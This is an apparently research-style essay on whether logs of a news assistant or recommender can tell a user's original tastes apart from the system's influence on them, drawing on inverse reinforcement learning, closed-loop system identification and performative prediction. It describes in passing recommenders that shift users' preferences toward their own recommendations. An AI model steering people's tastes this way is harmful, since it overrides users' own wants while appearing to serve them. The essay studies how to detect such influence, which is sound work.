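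They also tried this on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Using behaviour at a discount factor of 0.95, they fitted a reward from six different starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added behaviour at a discount factor of 0.25, the fits consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from numerical errors about a tenth as large as before. They gave the algorithm the exact policies for both discount factors. With estimated policies, errors can grow considerably if the two environments are too alike.

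A baseline requires both sets of behaviour to come from before the assistant arrived, or at least from a time when the reader's tastes were the same. A paywall or a week without sports fixtures might provide the second set. The assistant's arrival also changes the environment, but using that change assumes that the assistant didn't change the reader's tastes, which is what is in doubt.

Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose the environments. In their most generous case, the experimenter decides what follows every action, and the procedure has these steps:

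1. Pair off the states and let the agent stay in one or move to the other. A single environment can hold all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In every remaining state, offer a choice between staying and a gamble on ending up in the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds, halving the range each time, until the agent is close to indifferent.

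If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 30% chance of the best state and a 70% chance of the worst, that state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 states and a tolerance of 0.01, the procedure needs about 21 environments, seven for each step.

Nobody can rearrange a reader's life this freely, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter with a limited menu, such as mazes that differ only in their walls. They recommend always picking the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most remaining candidate rewards, and prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy. In their simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best estimate from any single maze they tried was off by an average of more than 5 on the square it misjudged most. Unlike the agent in these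 experiments, a person might make mistakes and might change their goals as a result of being tested.

An analyst can reasonably accept any reward that fits a person's choices as long as nothing else changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine perfectly optimal choice and two common models of noisy choice. If a noisy model is correct and the environment stays the same, every reward that fits ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. Under perfectly optimal choice, the fitting rewards agree only on which policies are best. But if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change even slightly, there is no such guarantee under any of the three models. Some pairs of rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well are at distance 1 in the new environment, on a scale where 1 is the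 greatest possible distance.

An assistant is a new environment in this sense. If it sends every reader a summary of the economics news, anyone can join the conversation at work. The reader who enjoys economics still opens the economics news on 73% of mornings, but the reader who cared only about the conversation drops to 50%. An analyst who had attributed the original choices to enjoyment would conclude that the second reader had lost a taste for economics, although neither reader's wants had changed.

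### Less noise or stronger tastes

The assumed amount of noise causes a similar mistake. In a logit model, which economists often use for choices among several options, a person who values option $i$ at $v_i$ chooses it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ is again the noise. Suppose a reader's choices are 60% economics, 30% sport and 10% cooking, and a few months later they are 78%, 20% and 2%. This looks like a growing taste for economics and a fading one for cooking. But halving $\lambda$ squares each of the terms $e^{v_i/\lambda}$, so the ratio 6 : 3 : 1 becomes 36 : 9 : 1. Dividing by the total of 46 gives 78%, 20% and 2%, with every $v_i$ unchanged.

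The noise could halve because, for example, the headlines became clearer or the reader stopped choosing in a hurry. An analyst who keeps $\lambda$ fixed will then conclude that every difference in taste has doubled, because choices in this model depend only on the ratio $v_i/\lambda$. Repeating the same questions doesn't help distinguish less noise from stronger tastes, since the reader's inconsistency depends on the same ratio.

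The pattern across options gives some evidence. If only the taste for economics had grown, sport and cooking would still split the remaining 22% three to one, at about 16.5% and 5.5%, so shares of 20% and 2% rule out that explanation. They don't rule out a real change in tastes that doubled all the differences, and this check is impossible if economics and sport are the only options. Prices give better evidence. If some articles cost money, less noise also makes the reader respond more strongly to the price, whereas stronger tastes for the articles do not. This test works only if money matters as much to the reader as before.

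A wrong noise level does limited damage. The reader prefers economics to sport and sport to cooking in both periods, and Skalse and Abate prove that a standard noisy model still ranks all policies correctly when its noise level is wrong. They can guarantee this for no other mistake about the choice model. A slightly wrong discount factor, or slightly wrong beliefs about what follows each action, can produce an inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. These are worst cases and don't show how often such errors occur in practice. An analyst can trust the order of a person's preferences more than their strength, but influence often shows up first as a change in strength.

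### When the decision procedure is unknown too

In all of these cases the analyst knows roughly how the reader turns wants into choices. Behaviour depends on both a person's goal and how they choose, so without that knowledge many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. A reader who opens economics articles every morning may want economics and choose well. They may also want to avoid economics but always choose the worst option by their own standards, or want nothing in particular and open the articles out of fixed habit. All three explanations fit the same log, but an assistant acting on the second would hide every economics article.

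Preferring simple explanations of behaviour does not rule out wrong ones. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in 2018 for a learner that infers a person's goal and decision procedure together from one stream of behaviour. If the learner favours pairs that are simple overall, there are always degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour but misdescribe the person.

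The example of the reader shows why. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The habit with no goal contains little more than that, and the perverse reader is the sensible one with two minus signs added. A true account of a person is longer, because it separates what they want from their impatience, forgetfulness and misjudgements. That separation doesn't help reproduce the behaviour already observed, so a preference for short explanations gives no reason to keep it.

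We already know a good deal about how people make mistakes, and even a modest assumption helps. Suppose the reader chooses every option at least occasionally and the best one most often. Skalse and Abate prove that an analyst who then uses a standard noisy model still infers the right optimal policies, even though the reader actually chooses in some other way. The assumption rules out the perverse reader, but it doesn't determine how much better the best option is.

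More detailed knowledge of human error makes it easier to infer what a person wants from their choices. Some readers plan to read a long economics essay at the weekend, then open the sports page on Saturday. A model that assumes steady discounting can't easily explain this, but one that lets people overvalue the immediate future can account for both the plan and the lapse. Skalse and Abate cite IRL work by Evans and colleagues that includes this kind of impatience, and work by Singh and colleagues that includes attitudes to risk. They also report that Chan and colleagues tested many models from psychology and found that a wrong model could cause large errors and that a more accurate one reduced them.

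I'm inclined to accept this reply for the perverse reader, whom nobody seriously expects to meet.

The assumption that people most often choose what they like best is less convincing when they choose out of habit. Some readers open whatever is at the top of the screen, so their most frequent choice may not be their favorite, and the log would not show that the assumption had failed.

### People who are still learning what they like

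A reader's most frequent choice can also be misleading when the reader hasn't yet found out what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before settling on thrillers. In the paper's model, a learner with a fixed reward function $R^*$ takes actions and experiences the rewards, while a predictor sees only the actions and tries to infer $R^*$. How well the predictor can do this depends on how the learner learns.

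One possibility is a "no-regret" learner. Its total shortfall after $T$ choices, compared with always taking the best action, satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R_{\text{best}} - R^*(a_t)\big) \le f(T),$$

where $R_{\text{best}}$ is the reward of the best action, $a_t$ is the action taken at step $t$, and $f(T)/T$ shrinks to zero. To do nearly as well as this learner, the predictor can simply assume that the learner's last action was the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the predictor's own shortfall is then at most $1 + f(T)$.

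However, the predictor is not guaranteed to learn more than which action is best. Suppose the learner takes the first action every time. It has no regret if only that action is rewarding or if all actions are equally rewarding, so the constant reward again fits its choices. Any estimate must be badly wrong in at least one of these cases, and the total error grows in proportion to $T$ however long the predictor watches.

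In the other case, the learner keeps making noisy choices while its estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The predictor can then recover the full set of rewards, up to a constant, by counting how often the learner takes each action and taking the logarithms of those counts. If the learner's total error grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, the predictor's total error grows at about the same rate, so its average error per step shrinks towards zero. This requires the predictor to know the noise level and the learner to have tried every action. The bound becomes much looser when some actions are rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a further bound on how well the predictor can match the learner's choice probabilities, but have not proved it.

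These guarantees take time to become useful, which is a problem for a baseline. A new subscriber might open economics 30% of the time in the first month and 60% in the sixth, just from discovering that they enjoy it. If the assistant was there from the start, most of the informative choices come after exposure began. It is also less clear what the baseline should be, because the subscriber's initial tendency to choose economics reflected ignorance about it, while they may have been capable of enjoying it all along.

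### Accepting a default to save effort

People who know exactly what they like may still not bother to ask for it. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model people who use a generative AI for a task they could do themselves, such as a journalist writing an article with a certain political slant. Each user has a preferred output $\theta$, and these preferences follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The user can tell the AI nothing, or can send a message $s$ that equals $\theta$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_U$. More precise messages take more effort. The AI then produces

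$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_U^2}\,s + \frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_U^2}\,\mu,$$

a weighted average of the message and the population's mean preference. A user who says nothing gets the mean, which is the default. Users weigh the mismatch against the effort, and can also do the task alone at a fixed cost.

Users close to the average accept the default, more unusual users explain what they want, and the most unusual work alone. In Castro and colleagues' illustrative case, with $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and a cost of 1 per unit of information, the formulas imply that everyone within 0.87 of the average, about 61% of users, accepts the default. A journalist at 0.8 therefore publishes an article at 0, while a journalist at 1.4 explains what they want and publishes one at 0.96 on average. The gap between what users want and what they get is largest for those just inside the 0.87 cutoff,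 not for the most unusual users.

An analyst who sees the default output therefore learns only that the user's preference lies between −0.87 and 0.87. For example, journalists with preferences of −0.8 and 0.8 publish the same article even though they lean in opposite directions. When users send a message, the average output is still closer to the mean than their preference is, but an analyst who knew how much weight users give to effort could correct for this.

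None of these users has changed their mind, so this is not influence, even though the logged choices of a varied population would become more uniform once the AI arrived. The problem also existed before AI. A front page put together by editors is a default too, and the record of a reader who accepted it for years reflects the editors' choices as much as the reader's own taste.

Castro and colleagues' model assumes fully informed, rational users, each with a single fixed preference, and they don't test it on real people. But it makes a prediction that could help distinguish users who are saving effort from users whose tastes have changed. They prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs become more varied as it gets easier for users to explain what they want. If a simpler way of giving instructions brought back much of the lost variety, the users had probably kept their preferences and had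 only stopped expressing them.

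## Testing whether a log can separate taste from influence

Suppose the analyst has solved all of these problems and can read the reader's exact taste from each round's choices. Suppose also that only the assistant disturbs that taste, so the noise $w_t$ in the running model is zero. Even then, a log that starts with the assistant's first suggestion can fit two opposite baselines.

### One log and two baselines

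On the first day the assistant has no data about the reader, so it shows the economics article that every new user gets ($u_0 = 1$). The reader's first recorded choice comes after this article, so the log reveals $x_1$ but not $x_0$. From then on, the assistant shows an item halfway between indifference and the reader's current taste, so $u_t = 0.5\,x_t$.

Now compare two worlds. In world A, persistence is 0.9 and influence is 0.1, so tastes last and suggestions hardly affect them. In world B, persistence is 0.5 and influence is 0.9, so half of a taste disappears each round and suggestions largely replace it. Putting the assistant's rule into the model gives

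$$\text{A: } x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + 0.1\,(0.5\,x_t) = 0.95\,x_t, \qquad \text{B: } x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + 0.9\,(0.5\,x_t) = 0.95\,x_t.$$

If the first reading is 0.6, the next three are 0.57, 0.54 and 0.51 in both worlds. The exposure in each round is half the taste, so the exposures also match.

Solving $0.6 = a\,x_0 + b\,u_0$ for $x_0$ gives the baselines. In world A, $x_0 = (0.6 - 0.1)/0.9 = 0.56$, so the reader liked economics from the start. In world B, $x_0 = (0.6 - 0.9)/0.5 = -0.60$, so the reader preferred sport about as strongly until the first article reversed that preference.

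Any $a$ and $b$ with $a + 0.5\,b = 0.95$ produce the same log, but the baseline they imply falls from 0.63 when $b = 0$ to zero when $b = 0.6$ and −0.60 when $b = 0.9$. An analyst who assumes that the assistant has no influence will estimate a baseline of 0.63 and then predict every later reading perfectly.

Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a system has discovered what people already wanted. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains that a platform can predict well either by learning people's preferences or by steering people towards whatever it predicts. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* points out that many working recommenders treat tastes as fixed, and shows that, under certain conditions, such a recommender can learn a population's preferences while shifting those preferences towards its own recommendations.

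### Why a fixed rule hides the assistant's effect

Control engineers met this problem in industrial plants. They often have to work out how a process behaves while a regulator is adjusting it, because removing the regulator would be unsafe or would disrupt production. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, use an example that is the running model with noise added. Let the rule be $u_t = g\,x_t$. Then for any number $\gamma$,

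$$(a - \gamma g)\,x_t + (b + \gamma)\,g\,x_t = (a + bg)\,x_t,$$

so a persistence of $a - \gamma g$ and an influence of $b + \gamma$ fit the data exactly as well as the true values. With $g = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, this turns world A into world B.

Random noise in the reader's taste doesn't help, because it enters both worlds in the same way. Knowing $g$ doesn't help either, so even the company that wrote the assistant's rule can't use that knowledge to subtract the rule's effect. Knowing $a$ from some other source would help. If persistence is 0.9, the remaining 0.05 must equal $0.5\,b$, so influence is 0.1.

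A better statistical method can't tell the two worlds apart because they are observationally equivalent. Most common methods are closely related anyway. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) shows that they differ mainly in how they describe the process and its noise.

An analyst who ignores the order of events and only compares tastes with exposures will find that taste is always twice exposure. This ratio arises because the assistant's rule sets exposure to half of taste, but the analyst could easily and confidently conclude that suggestions have a powerful effect. Gustavsson and colleagues give this as a known failure of methods based on correlations.

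Power grids are an intermediate case. *Closed-Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines how the current drawn by an electrical load relates to its voltage. The measured relationship is a weighted mixture of the load's own behaviour and the response of the rest of the network, and the weights depend on where the disturbances start. If they all start inside the load, the measurements show only the network's response. Similarly, if every change in the log starts with the reader, comparing tastes with exposures shows only how the assistant responds.

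### Conditions that make the two effects separable

The exposures have to vary in some way that the reader's current taste doesn't fully determine. This happens if something outside the loop also affects what the assistant shows, such as a news event that fills everyone's page with economics, or random variation that the designers add. It also happens if the assistant switches between rules.

Gustavsson and colleagues put both possibilities into one condition. Let $y_t$ hold the $n_y$ quantities the analyst reads from the person, $u_t$ the $n_u$ quantities the assistant controls, and $v_t$ any outside signals. Suppose the assistant uses $r$ different rules, each for a substantial share of the log, and that rule $i$ is $u_t = F_i\,y_t + K_i\,v_t$. If the outside signals vary enough, the analyst can identify the system without further assumptions about its structure exactly when

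$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} K_1 & \cdots & K_r & F_1 & \cdots & F_r \\ 0 & \cdots & 0 & I & \cdots & I \end{pmatrix} = n_u + n_y.$$

The rank counts the independent combinations of exposure and taste that appear in the log. The running model has one exposure and one taste, so the rank must be two. A single rule with no outside signal gives one column, $(0.5, 1)$, in which exposure is always half of taste. A second rule with $g = 0.2$ adds the column $(0.2, 1)$, which is not a multiple of the first, so the rank is two. An outside signal would instead add the column $(K, 0)$, which also raises the rank to two unless $K$ is zero.

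Without outside signals, the number of rules must be at least $1 + n_u/n_y$. Two are enough for one taste and one kind of exposure. An assistant that controls both the subject of an article and the tone of its headline needs three if the log yields only one measure of taste. The rules must also differ in how they select each attribute whose influence is being measured. Suppose the log tracks a reader's tastes in subject and length, and an update changes how the assistant picks subjects but not lengths. There are enough rules, but the influence on the reader's taste in length can't be identified because both rules pick lengths the same way.

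Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström show in *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control* that switching between enough linear feedback rules always makes a system as identifiable as it would be without feedback. The number of rules needed depends only on the numbers of inputs and outputs, however complicated the system is.

A single fixed rule can sometimes be enough. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived the exact condition for one input and one output. Let the reader's next taste depend on the last $n_A$ tastes and the last $n_B$ exposures, with an extra delay of $k$ rounds before exposures take effect. Let the assistant's rule use $n_G$ earlier tastes as well as the current one, and $n_F$ earlier exposures. The condition is

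$$\max(n_F - n_B,\; k + n_G - n_A) \ge n_P,$$

where $n_P$ counts certain cancellations between the closed loop and the noise, and is zero when the noise is independent from round to round. The running model has $n_A = n_B = 1$ and zeros elsewhere, so the left side is −1 and the condition fails. If the assistant also looks one round back, $n_G = 1$ and the condition holds.

For example, suppose the rule is $u_t = 0.3\,x_t + 0.2\,x_{t-1}$. The next taste is then $0.93\,x_t + 0.02\,x_{t-1}$ in world A and $0.77\,x_t + 0.18\,x_{t-1}$ in world B. As long as random changes keep the last two tastes from being perfectly correlated, the analyst can estimate both coefficients and divide the second by 0.2 to get $b$.

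This works only if the reader's own next taste doesn't depend directly on their taste in the round before the current one. A reader whom the assistant doesn't influence, but whose next taste is naturally $0.77\,x_t + 0.18\,x_{t-1}$, would produce exactly the same log as the reader in world B. Gustavsson and colleagues construct such alternatives for any fixed linear rule without noise or outside signals, and conclude that no one can tell from the data afterwards whether the system was identifiable.

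*Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result under weaker technical assumptions. It shows that added test signals are unnecessary when the controller has enough memory or delay relative to the system. Engineers can sometimes use the physics of a process to justify an assumption about memory, but nobody knows how many past months a reader's taste depends on. For people, a change of rule is therefore much better evidence than a complicated rule.

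### An ordinary policy update as an experiment

Suppose engineers think the assistant follows its users too closely, so they lower its multiplier from 0.5 to 0.2. Each reader's taste now shrinks faster in one world than in the other.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence $a$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Influence $b$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Next taste as a multiple of present taste, before the update | 0.95 | 0.95 |
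| Next taste as a multiple of present taste, after the update | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Baseline, if $u_0 = 1$ and $x_1 = 0.6$ | 0.56 | −0.60 |

A reader whose taste is 0.5 at the time of the update will be at 0.46 one round later in world A and at 0.34 in world B. To recover the parameters, write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the multiples before and after the update, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the two settings of the rule. Then

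$$b = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{g_1 - g_2}, \qquad a = s_1 - g_1 b, \qquad x_0 = \frac{x_1 - b\,u_0}{a}.$$

In world A this gives $b = 0.03/0.3 = 0.1$, and in world B it gives $b = 0.27/0.3 = 0.9$.

Zhu, Yan and Zhu, in *MPC closed-loop identification without excitation*, switch the weights in an industrial controller so that the data become informative without any test signal. Switching can also be efficient. Gustavsson and colleagues analysed a process as simple as the running model, with a limit on how much its output could vary. Alternating between the two best proportional rules gave as much information as the best fixed rule with an added random signal. Except in one special case, no input that ignored the output could give as much.

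A company's updates will rarely be that well chosen, and small ones are not very useful for estimating $b$. If the analyst knows each multiple to within about 0.01, an update from 0.5 to 0.2 gives $b$ to within about 0.05, but an update from 0.5 to 0.45 gives it only to within about 0.28.

The calculation also assumes that $a$ and $b$ stayed the same when the rule changed. Suppose the reader lives in world A, but a busy period at work reduces persistence from 0.9 to 0.66 just as the update arrives. The multiple after the update is then $0.66 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, the same as in world B, so the analyst will report a baseline of −0.60 when the true value is 0.56. A fall in persistence of only 0.03 would still double the estimate of $b$ from 0.1 to 0.2 and lower the estimated baseline to 0.47.

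A rollback provides a partial check. If engineers restore the old multiplier of 0.5, the old multiple of 0.95 should return. If persistence had dropped to 0.66 for good, the multiple would be 0.71 instead. The mistaken explanation would then fit only if persistence fell on the day of the update and recovered on the day of the rollback. Releasing the update to some readers earlier than others also helps, because the analyst can compare the two groups over the same weeks and remove the effect of anything that happened to everyone.

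The same $a$ and $b$ must also have applied in the first round, since the baseline comes from running the model backwards through the stock item. This is a strong assumption, because a new user may pay more attention to the first suggestion than to the hundredth, or may distrust the assistant at first. An update a year later can't show which happened.

The reason for the update also matters. If engineers lowered the multiplier because readers were already losing interest in economics, the analyst might mistake that decline for an effect of the update. The update also changes which articles readers see, so the choice model has to account for what was on offer. Otherwise, the analyst will mistake the new selection of articles for a change in taste.

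Lasting disturbances can also mislead an analyst. If a new job raises a reader's interest in economics for several months, the assistant will show more economics in response, and an analyst who treats disturbances as independent over time may credit the assistant with the job's effect. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues explain in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) that feedback lets noise affect both the input and the output of a process, so methods that ignore the loop need an accurate description of the noise. In linear systems, methods that first estimate the whole loop can avoid this requirement, but they need a known controller and an outside signal.

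### When a prediction affects the outcome it predicts

Machine learning researchers have studied a similar problem with predictions about people. A bank that predicts a customer will default may charge that customer more interest, which makes default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when existing data can separate the effect of such a prediction from that of the customer's own circumstances.

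They write $X$ for what the predictor knows about a person, $\hat Y = f(X)$ for its prediction and $Y$ for the outcome. The target is

$$\mathcal{M}_Y(x, \hat y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y \mid X = x,\ \operatorname{do}(\hat Y = \hat y)\,\big],$$

the average outcome for people with features $x$ if someone set their prediction to $\hat y$. In one round of the running model, $X$ is the reader's present taste, $\hat Y$ is the exposure and $Y$ is the next taste.

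Most predictors are deterministic, so everyone with the same $x$ gets the same prediction, and the data contain only one value of $\hat y$ for each $x$. A function that ignores the prediction and returns $\mathcal{M}_Y(x, f(x))$ fits those data perfectly, even if the prediction has a large effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect cannot be identified in this case unless something more is known about its form. Worlds A and B are an example, with $f(x) = 0.5x$.

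They identify three exceptions.

**Random predictions.** If the predictor adds noise, people with the same features get different predictions, and the analyst can compare their outcomes. The comparison covers only predictions that had some chance of occurring for those features. Noise with no upper limit, which some systems add to protect privacy, therefore allows conclusions about any new predictor, while bounded noise allows conclusions only about similar ones. A bank has reasons not to assign interest rates at random, but the data behind a prediction may already be noisy. For example, an exam score is a noisy measure of ability, so students of equal ability get different predictions. An analyst who knows the size of that measurement error can use it. An assistant that infers taste from a few erratic clicks makes the same kind of error.

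A log can separate taste from influence if the predictor is too complicated for the assumed family of direct effects to reproduce. Suppose the outcome is $\alpha x + \beta \hat y$, where $x$ is a person's features and $\hat y = \gamma x^2 + \xi x$ is the prediction. If the analyst knows that the direct effect of $x$ is linear, any curve in the outcome must come from the prediction, and dividing the coefficient on $x^2$ by $\gamma$ gives $\beta$. If $\gamma = 0$, there is no curve and $\beta$ is again unidentifiable. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that predictors are often complicated enough, because modern models have far more parameters than the relationships they describe.

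**Discrete predictions.** Suppose the assistant shows an economics article at 1 to readers whose taste is above zero, and a sports article at −1 to everyone else. Readers just above and just below zero have almost the same taste but see opposite articles. Their next tastes differ by $2b$, which is 0.2 in world A and 1.8 in world B. This comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity, measures the effect near the cutoff. Extending the result to other readers requires assuming that the effects of taste and exposure add together.

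The exception for complicated predictors is the least convincing for human tastes, for the same reason as the rule with a longer memory. A reader's taste may follow a curve without any influence from the assistant. For example, someone mildly interested in economics might lose interest while an enthusiast becomes more enthusiastic. The log would look the same as if the assistant had caused these changes, and the analyst would wrongly attribute the curve to influence. A cutoff requires a much weaker assumption, that readers on either side of it are alike.

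Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results with US census data on income. The personal characteristics were real, but the researchers simulated the effect of predictions so that they would know the right answer. They generated training data under one predictor, then tested whether a model fitted to those data could forecast outcomes under a very different predictor, trained on shuffled incomes. They tested the model with and without the recorded predictions as an input.

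With a deterministic linear predictor and 200,000 training examples, including the predictions as an input made the forecasts worse. The fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, including the part due to people's own characteristics, and it failed when the predictor changed. The model without predictions also made errors, but they were smaller in this experiment. When the researchers added even a small amount of random noise to the predictor, gave it squared terms, or rounded its outputs, the model with predictions did about as well as one trained directly on data from the new predictor. A log of exposures can therefore mislead an analyst who doesn't check how the exposures varied.

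Moderate amounts of data were also enough when the conditions held. But with 5,000 examples, errors grew as the new predictor moved further from the old one, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing predictors gradually.

Leaving predictions out adds error that more data of the same kind won't reduce whenever predictions affect outcomes and the predictor changes. If the effect is linear with strength $\alpha$, the extra mean squared error under a new predictor is $\alpha^2$ times the mean squared difference between the old and new predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore urge organisations to record what their systems predicted, and note that few benchmark datasets contain this information.

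Their theory assumes that predictions change outcomes without changing people's features, and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. Neither assumption quite holds for a reader, because the taste produced in one round is the starting point for the next, and the reader may send articles to friends. The basic framework that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review has a similar limit, because it assumes that reusing a model produces the same distribution of data. In the running model, the same rule produces a taste of 0.57 in one round and 0.54 in the next. The results still apply to a single round if the analyst can observe the reader's taste at the start of it, but they don't apply to the first round, where that observation is missing.

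### What to check in an existing log

An analyst can check three things before fitting any model:

1. **Did the system record what each person saw, starting with the first exposure?** Recommendation lists are not enough if people also found articles elsewhere, as the news app that Park audited shows. The first exposure matters most for the baseline. If the analyst knows only that the stock item was somewhere between 0 and 1, the baseline lies between 0.56 and 0.67 in world A, but anywhere from −0.60 to 1.20 in world B, even though $a$ and $b$ are known exactly.

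2. **Did the policy change for reasons unrelated to the person?** Release notes, outages and rollbacks can supply the dates and the reasons. A change made to cut computing costs is more useful than one made because users were leaving. A rule that adjusts itself to each reader doesn't count as a change of policy, since its adjustments are part of the feedback. The analyst should also list whatever else changed on the same dates.

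3. **Did similar people see different things?** Take two readers with a taste of 0.6, one of whom sees an article at 0.3 and the other, on an older version of the app, one at 0.1. Their next tastes are 0.57 and 0.55 in world A, but 0.57 and 0.39 in world B. The readers must be alike in everything that affects both what the assistant shows them and how their tastes develop. If the assistant used browsing histories that the log leaves out, two readers who look identical to the analyst may have seen different articles because they already wanted different things. New users are a good place to look. If the stock item was economics in some weeks and sport in others, and similar people joined in both, the gap between their first readings measures the influence of the first exposure directly.

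## How fast evidence of the starting preference fades

An analyst who knows persistence and influence can recover the baseline by measuring the reader's taste just after the first suggestion and running the model one step backwards, provided the measurement is exact. Real measurements come from a few clicks and contain errors. The analyst therefore needs many of them, and each one depends less than the last on where the reader started.

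Researchers who study how systems change often don't estimate the starting state. In *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024) work out how a hidden state responds to inputs, motivated partly by the case of a person whose preferences shift in response to recommendations. They set the starting state to zero "without loss of generality" and treat the remaining effect of older states as an error that shrinks exponentially. *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems* (2016) also leaves the starting value out of its estimation, because its effect fades in a long series. Both choices are reasonable for learning how a system changes, but an analyst who makes them can estimate $a$ and $b$ accurately and still have no estimate of the starting preference, $x_0$.

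### Whether the starting taste is observable

A system is observable if its inputs and outputs together determine its starting state. *Duality of Stochastic Observability and Constructability and Links to Fisher Information* contrasts observability with constructability, which concerns the final state (Boyacıoğlu and van Breugel, 2024). Recovering the reader's baseline requires observability, whereas an assistant that only has to serve their present taste needs constructability.

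For a linear system without noise, there is a simple test. Let the matrix $\Phi$ describe how the state moves in one round, and let $C$ describe which parts of it the readings show. Readings from round 1 onwards depend on the starting state through

$$\begin{pmatrix} C\Phi \\ C\Phi^2 \\ C\Phi^3 \\ \vdots \end{pmatrix}.$$

The starting state is observable exactly when the rank of this matrix equals the number of quantities in the state. The running model has one taste, so the matrix is the single column $(a, a^2, a^3, \dots)$. Its rank is one unless $a = 0$, so the baseline is observable if any of the taste carries over.

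The test is more useful with two tastes. Suppose the reader also has a taste for long articles, but the log shows only choices of subject. If the two tastes develop separately, the column for length contains only zeros, and no amount of data on subjects will reveal the taste for length. Now suppose each taste has a persistence of 0.9, and a fifth of the taste for length is added to the taste for economics each round, because economics articles tend to be long. The first two readings then depend on the two starting tastes with weights (0.9, 0.2) and (0.81, 0.36). Neither pair is a multiple of the other, so two exact readings determine both starting tastes.

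### What an endless log is worth

A persistence of 0.9 and a persistence of 0.01 both pass the rank test, although the second leaves almost nothing to measure. To compare them, suppose the analyst knows $a$, $b$ and every exposure. Each reading $y_t$ equals the taste $x_t$ plus an independent error with variance $s^2$, and nothing else disturbs the taste. Subtracting the effect of the exposures leaves

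$$y_t - b\,(a^{t-1}u_0 + a^{t-2}u_1 + \dots + u_{t-1}) = a^t x_0 + \text{error}.$$

Dividing by $a^t$ gives an estimate of $x_0$ whose error variance is $s^2/a^{2t}$. The reciprocal, $a^{2t}/s^2$, is the reading's Fisher information about the baseline, and the information from separate readings adds up. A direct reading of the baseline, taken before the first exposure, would supply $1/s^2$. Measured in direct readings, an endless log that starts at round 1 is therefore worth

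$$a^2 + a^4 + a^6 + \dots = \frac{a^2}{1-a^2}.$$

Watching the reader forever afterwards gives as much evidence of the starting preference as 4.26 direct readings in world A, where persistence is 0.9, and one third of a reading in world B, where it is 0.5. Below the break-even persistence of 0.71, asking the reader once beforehand would have given more evidence.

By the Cramér–Rao bound, the variance of an unbiased estimate cannot be lower than the reciprocal of the information. If a single reading has a standard error of 0.3, an unbiased estimate of the baseline has a standard error of at least 0.15 in world A and 0.52 in world B. The true baseline in world B is −0.60, so even with an endless log, we often could not tell that the reader had preferred sport.

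Most of the information also comes early. With monthly rounds, the first year supplies 92% of the total in world A, and the first reading supplies 75% in world B. Taking readings more often helps only if it brings in more evidence. A taste that keeps 90% of its strength over a month keeps about 97% over a week, so weekly readings as accurate as the monthly ones would together be worth 18.5 direct readings. But if each weekly reading uses a quarter as many clicks, its error variance is four times as large, and together they are worth only 4.6 direct readings.

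These totals assume that a neutral article is as informative as any other. In Sattar and colleagues' model, the response is the product of the item and the state, plus noise. An article at position 0.5 then gives a quarter of the information of one at position 1, and a neutral article, at position 0, gives none. If the reader saw only neutral articles in rounds 1 to 6, the log in world A would be worth at most 1.2 direct readings instead of 4.26.

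The constant pull towards a starting opinion in Lanzetti and colleagues' model would keep the evidence from fading away. For example, if persistence is 0.8 and each round adds $0.1\,x_0$ to the taste, the effect of the baseline settles at half its original size. Each later reading then provides a quarter as much evidence as a direct one, and the total evidence grows without limit. But the analyst would have to know how strong the pull is, and may not be able to learn that from a log of the same kind.

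### Random shocks and missing exposures

Tastes also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant. These changes carry over into later readings, so averaging the readings doesn't remove them the way it removes measurement errors, which are independent from one reading to the next.

Boyacıoğlu and van Breugel give a formula for the information that remains. For a single taste, let $r$ be the variance of the shocks divided by $s^2$, and let $F$ be the value, in direct readings, of a log that includes a reading of the baseline itself. Then

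$$F = 1 + \frac{a^2F}{1 + rF},$$

and a log that starts at round 1 is worth $F - 1$.

| Persistence | No shocks | Shock variance a tenth of $s^2$ | Shock variance equal to $s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 2.70 | 0.62 |
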